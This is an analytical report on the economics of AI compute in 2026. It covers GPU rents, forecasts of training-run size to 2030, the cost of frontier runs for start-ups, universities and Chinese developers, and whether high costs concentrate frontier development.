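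If credit tightens, neoclouds and developers that depend on borrowing cancel orders. Budgets hardly grow, and rents fall less than they do when supply catches up, because fewer new chips arrive to push them down. This would affect the largest developers only if lenders lost confidence in the guarantors as well as the neoclouds.

The ranges overlap a lot, and they are probably too narrow. A developer that used a quarter of its yearly compute for one run would reach 2.5 times the top of its range. If it instead used most of its training compute for reinforcement learning, at 15% utilisation, the run would be less than half as large. Extra compute may also improve models less than it used to. Nesov expects a run of 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2031, but it would need fifteen times as much fresh training data as is available, so the model would have to train on the same text several times.

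The scenarios' rents in 2030 differ by a factor of 2.7, and their budgets by a factor of eight. Rental prices therefore matter less in a forecast to 2030 than in one for the next year, when budgets and chip deliveries are largely settled.

### High rents point both ways

High rents show that customers value compute, which is a reason to expect more investment, but they also mean that each dollar buys less. Suppose customers' budgets rise by 50% in a year when nobody can add GPUs. Rents rise by 50%, and everyone ends up with the same compute as before. A forecaster who looked only at spending would wrongly think that training had sped up, and looking only at rents might lead them to expect a speedup soon.

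GPU rents well above the cost of new capacity should lower the forecast of training-run size for the coming year, because supply can't respond that fast. They should raise the forecast for two or three years out, when the data centers those rents paid for begin to open. If rents stay high for longer than that, something is stopping supply from responding, and the later forecast should come down too.

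Rents therefore tell a forecaster much more alongside the number of chips sold.

| Observation | Shortage persists | Supply catches up | Credit contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year contract rents stay well above owners' costs while chip sales grow | More likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Contract rents fall for several months while chip sales grow | Less likely | More likely | Little change |
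| Chip sales stall and lenders turn down loans backed by good customers | Less likely | Less likely | More likely |
| Developers offer spare capacity and find no takers | Less likely | More likely | More likely |
| Developers' revenue growth drops below 50% a year | Less likely | More likely | More likely |

Revenue growth still strongly suggested a compute shortage in the summer of 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. You and Bye note that, by a very naive extrapolation, tripling every year would make frontier AI as large as today's world economy in about six years, so either growth has to slow before then or the economy has to change radically.

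For 2027, continued shortage looks more likely than either alternative. In November, B200 rents were still far above the cost of ownership, and they had been falling from their autumn peak for only weeks. By 2030, supply is more likely to have caught up. Four years is long enough to build data centers and power plants and to expand chip factories, and rents like those of 2026 give companies a strong incentive to do so. A reasonable central forecast for the largest run in 2030 is somewhat below 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or growth of a little under threefold a year from Nesov's figure for 2026.

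None of the scenarios allows for a law that caps the size of training runs or makes developers wait between them. Rents and company accounts are little help in predicting such a law. If runs would otherwise triple each year, a one-year halt would cut the largest run in 2030 to a third of its forecast size. A cap might also lower rents, because developers would move chips from training to serving customers. Anyone watching only the price of a GPU-hour could mistake the drop for supply catching up with demand.

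## Who can afford frontier development at these prices?

In late 2026, $250 million would have rented enough GPU time for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about a fifth the size of xAI's Grok 4. But many buyers with that much money couldn't have found the GPUs on acceptable terms, and the final training run is only a small part of a frontier developer's costs.

### The price of one run

The table assumes 16-bit training at 35% utilisation. It uses $2.74 an hour for H100s, which EconoTimes reported for transactions in mid-October, and $6.94 for B200s, from Silicon Data's November 19 index.

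| Run size (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost on H100s | B200-hours | Cost on B200s | B200s needed to finish in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 million | $22 million | 3.5 million | $24 million | 1,500 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 80 million | $220 million | 35 million | $245 million | 14,700 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 800 million | $2.2 billion | 350 million | $2.4 billion | 147,000 |

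For comparison, Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024, and Nesov puts the largest run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Training at 8 bits with the same utilisation would halve the costs.

A developer also needs compute for experiments and for serving users. Final training runs probably took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025. At that share, a developer with a $245 million final run would spend at least $1 billion on compute in total. Abandoning one run halfway and starting again would add about $120 million.

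Staff can cost more than the training run. As an illustration, 300 researchers paid an average of $1 million a year would cost $300 million a year. The best-known researchers earn far more, and Epoch AI mentions the "enormous compensation packages" that Meta offered when it rebuilt its AI lab in 2025. Data costs are harder to estimate because most of the deals are private. Developers license text, pay experts to write and grade examples, and build simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

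Serving a popular model brings in revenue, but the developer has to reserve the chips before it knows how many customers will come.

### Long commitments buy lower prices

In the independent newsletter *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used company disclosures to compare what different customers pay for a megawatt of AI capacity. The table converts some of these figures to prices per GPU-hour, assuming about 480 Blackwell GPUs per megawatt.

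| Customer | Price per megawatt per year | Rough price per GPU-hour | Cost of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run | Length of commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, renting from the neocloud IREN | $9.7 million | $2.30 | $80 million | Five years |
| Nscale's customers, on average | $13.5 million | $3.20 | $110 million | Five years or more |
| IREN's recent three-year customers | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 | Over $170 million | Three years |
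| CoreWeave's short-term customers | About $40 million | $9.50 | $340 million | Three to six months |

The same run costs about four times as much at CoreWeave's short-term price as at Microsoft's. A discount for commitment explains only part of the gap, because the companies also signed at different times, for different chips, and with customers of different credit quality. CoreWeave also raised prices by about 25% in July. Its figure may be based on a different definition of a megawatt, so the true gap could be narrower or wider.

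Microsoft got its low price by committing to pay IREN about $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts. Microsoft's standard purchase terms let it cancel without cause, but the IREN contract removes that right. Because the commitment is firm and Microsoft has excellent credit, IREN accepts a price barely above what the site and its GPUs cost to build, and it can borrow more cheaply.

A hyperscaler that trains on its own chips pays the cost of ownership, which is about $4.25 an hour for a B200 that earns revenue for four years, or $150 million for the 10<sup>26</sup> run. It also gives up the rent it could have collected. Cape Fear Advisors cite an HSBC estimate that hyperscalers earn $17–18 million per megawatt a year from customers, or $4.00–4.30 per GPU-hour. On these figures, a hyperscaler saves little by using its own chips instead of renting them out, but it doesn't have to find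 a supplier.

### Why $245 million may not buy a $245 million run

Suppose a start-up has $300 million and wants to spend $245 million of it on a 10<sup>26</sup> run. It needs 14,700 B200s for 100 days, which draw about 31 megawatts. If the only large cluster it can find comes with IREN's three-year terms, it has to commit to paying more than $1.8 billion.

The deposit alone would be too much for the start-up. Cape Fear Advisors report that IREN's recent customers paid 45–55% of the GPUs' cost in advance, compared with about a third for Microsoft. IREN's GPU servers for Microsoft cost $29 million per megawatt. At that price, the start-up would owe a deposit of $400–490 million, well above the full cost of its run.

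The start-up could try to sublet the cluster for the rest of the three years, but it would need investors to cover the deposit first, and it would lose money if rents fell.

Renting many small clusters instead wouldn't work well, because a large run needs its GPUs on one fast network and the start-up would have to connect 230 clusters of 64 GPUs. Even clusters of that size were hard to get in spring 2026. SemiAnalysis found that some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and that providers could choose when rentals started and ended. AI start-ups and smaller labs were agreeing to prepay more than 20% on contracts of over four years, terms that had been unusual.

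By late November, a buyer willing to pay for flexibility could consider the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. If SpaceX agreed to such a short rental, those GPUs could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 67 days for $400 million, 80% more than the same run would cost on H100s.

Spot prices can also change quickly enough to ruin a start-up's budget. Tunguz (2026) found that a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, but $1.80 more by spring 2026. Over the 35 million hours of a 10<sup>26</sup> run, the extra $1.52 an hour would come to $54 million.

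Most AI start-ups never attempt such a run. In October 2025, The Information reported that Ben Horowitz of a16z thought only a small subset of AI companies, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Labs, needed massive compute contracts. Many others still needed help getting chips, but for them the problem is finding a few hundred GPUs for a few months.

### Universities and public compute

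Small users have more choice but face prices that vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists on-demand H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour between March and July. At those prices, a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run would cost between $11 million and $99 million. The low end isn't realistic at that scale, because the cheapest listings are for shared or interruptible GPUs rather than thousands of GPUs on one network.

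Universities often get compute through a publicly funded system instead of renting it. *AquiLLM* describes an astronomy group that used H100s on Jetstream2, a US research cloud, to run an assistant that answers questions about the group's papers. The group chose a model with 27 billion parameters because many larger ones needed more GPU memory than the group had or responded too slowly. Its computing resources also limited how widely it could offer the assistant to the public.

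A public programme can support many projects like this and still be too small for frontier training. With 5,000 H100s, it could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run in 67 days, but a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would take 22 months, and no other project could use the machine during that time.

### Chinese developers

US export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's best chips through normal channels. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reported on April 30 that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China. A crackdown on smuggling had cut black-market supply while demand was growing. The Next Web (2026) puts the Chinese price in late 2025 at around 4 million yuan and the US list price at about $550,000. At eight GPUs per server, 14,700 GPUs would cost about $1.8 billion in China and $1.0 billion in the United States.

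Rents hadn't risen as far as purchase prices. The Next Web reports that a server on a short contract rents for up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.65 per GPU-hour, which is less than a B200 rented for in the United States in May. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would take more than three years to earn back its price, even if it were never idle and cost nothing to run. Many servers on the rental market had probably been bought before the price rise. Renting also lets Chinese companies keep restricted hardware off their own books, but smugglers can't easily supply thousands of matching GPUs.

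Large training runs are much less practical on the weaker chips that China can buy legally. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need more than 220,000 of them. IFP, a US think tank, notes that the US allowed some H20 exports in 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers* mentions that the US later loosened its policy on the H200, a better chip, by moving to case-by-case licences for exports to China.

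Switching to domestic chips also has an engineering cost that an hourly price wouldn't include. In an interview summarised in 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that DeepSeek designed its models around NVIDIA's Hopper chips and that the models run poorly on Google's TPUs. Models built for NVIDIA hardware would probably also need changes to run well on a Chinese chip. Public rental prices are little help in estimating the total cost of switching, because indexes such as Platts' cover only NVIDIA chips.

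According to Introl, Chinese developers also gained access to more than 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs by renting them offshore. If those were B200s on one network, they could do about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, less than half the compute used to train Llama 3.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to use these chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to firms with headquarters or parent companies in China. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies. Chinese developers may therefore benefit less than others if rents fall. In early December, the rule was still too new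 for anyone to know how many licences the US government would grant.

### The case that costs are concentrating frontier work

Revenue lets a leading developer buy more compute, which helps it build better models and win more revenue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google to expand its compute.

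OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly a fifth of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and their share was rising. Together they had about 3.3 gigawatts then, if an internal OpenAI estimate of Anthropic's capacity is right, and Patel expects them to have more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so the expansion would cost nearly $5 trillion. Patel's forecast is very aggressive, but almost no new competitor could afford even a fifth of that cost.

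Large developers may also get more from each chip. Patel argues that designing hardware, software and models together can give a 100-fold improvement, compared with eightfold from improving each separately. His numbers are illustrative, but a company that can influence a chip's design and adapt its models to it has an advantage over one that rents standard servers. Google is the clearest example because it designs both the TPU and the models that run on it.

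According to Patel, Huang resists this concentration by supporting neoclouds and less established AI labs, because NVIDIA would be in a weak position if a few companies with their own chips controlled the market. Cape Fear Advisors report that NVIDIA had $36 billion of commitments supporting AI clouds in July. The clouds can sell the capacity these commitments cover to other customers if they find a better price. But NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus helps one of the largest developers grow.

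### The case against

Patel says that the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year on SemiAnalysis' benchmark, and that better models contribute more to this drop than better hardware does. This is good evidence that using today's best capabilities will soon be cheap, but it doesn't measure the cost of training a model that has them.

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year, and rents stayed the same, a capability that costs $2.4 billion to train now would cost $800 million in one year and about $270 million in two. If the leader's largest run also grew 2.9-fold a year, its cost would reach about $20 billion over the same two years. By 2028, more companies could afford to train a model with 2026's frontier capabilities, but fewer could afford to compete at the frontier.

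Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can be cheaper still. The astronomers' assistant ran on a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 that an outside contributor had trained on examples derived from Anthropic's Claude. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or roughly $360 of H100 time. Buying a billion tokens of examples would cost about $5,000 at the price SemiAnalysis was paying for its own AI use in spring 2026, about $5 per million tokens, though output tokens usually cost more than the average.

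But this cheap step depends on two expensive models, the base model and the teacher. The astronomers chose the modified version after informal tests and knew of no independent benchmark for it. In their evaluation, the assistant was most reliable at finding stated facts and less reliable at combining sources. Distillation can spread a capability once someone has built it, unless the teacher's owner blocks distillation.

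Older chips do less to widen access. A 10<sup>25</sup> run on A100s would cost about $35 million at the October listing of $1.38 an hour, versus $22 million on H100s. At $0.80, the lowest A100 price IntuitionLabs lists, the run would still cost about $20 million and need more than 10,000 GPUs for 100 days. H100s are a better option, and SemiAnalysis says they can offer the best price for some training work, which is one reason they were so hard to find.

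Open-weight models are stronger evidence against concentration. The best are only months behind the leading closed models, and anyone with enough GPUs can use them without paying for pretraining. But the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Running it requires at least three eight-GPU H100 servers, which would cost about $48,000 a month at the October rent. A business might easily afford this, but the astronomy group had to choose a much smaller model.

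Cheap alternatives also threaten the revenue that funds the leaders. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that companies could do much of their work with fairly cheap models, and that the heaviest AI users were slowing their spending fastest. Parekh notes that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%. Long contracts partly protect a leader from rising rents. A smaller company that rents at short-term prices and competes with Anthropic to sell tokens has to pay more for compute while charging less for its tokens.

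I think the case for concentration is stronger for training the best models than for using good ones. More efficient algorithms and distillation bring old capabilities to many more developers, but they also help the leaders, who apply the same improvements to far more compute. Concentration would weaken if most customers decided that a model several months old was good enough. The leaders' revenue was still growing very quickly in summer 2026, so this hadn't happened on a large scale. The slower spending that autumn makes it more plausible.

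### Who gains if rents collapse?

If the B200's rent fell by three quarters, to about $1.75 an hour, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run would cost roughly $60 million. A start-up with cash but no contract could afford that, and owners with empty data centers would have little reason to insist on three-year terms.

A company that had signed for the same 14,700 GPUs at $4.75 an hour would still owe about $610 million a year, nearly $390 million more than the market price of about $225 million.

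Customers with longer commitments wouldn't necessarily lose more. From the November index price, the B200's rent would have to fall by about 30% to drop below the three-year price in the table, but by two thirds to drop below Microsoft's five-year price. The most exposed customers are those that signed take-or-pay contracts at high prices in 2026. They carry the loss as long as they can keep paying.

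The owner of the GPUs bears the risk of falling rental prices when customers can leave. After an initial period, Anthropic and Google could use the 90-day exit clauses in their SpaceX contracts to negotiate a lower price or go elsewhere.

Investors seemed to expect losses to reach well beyond the chip owners. On November 24, the day SemiAnalysis described a cooldown in prices, CoreWeave and Nebius shares each fell 11%, NVIDIA's fell nearly 6%, and Anthropic closed below its IPO price, according to an account in The Information quoted by Parekh. Other news affected these shares too, including the fading of a rally after Huang's return to NVIDIA.

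A collapse in rental prices wouldn't immediately take compute away from the leading developers. A company with a take-or-pay contract has already committed the money, so it may as well use the chips for more experiments or a larger training run. Newcomers would match the leaders' cost per GPU-hour long before they matched their total hours. Whether newcomers could raise money would depend on why rents fell. Investors might welcome a start-up with such low costs if suppliers had simply built too much, but cheap GPUs wouldn't be much help if customers had stopped buying AI.
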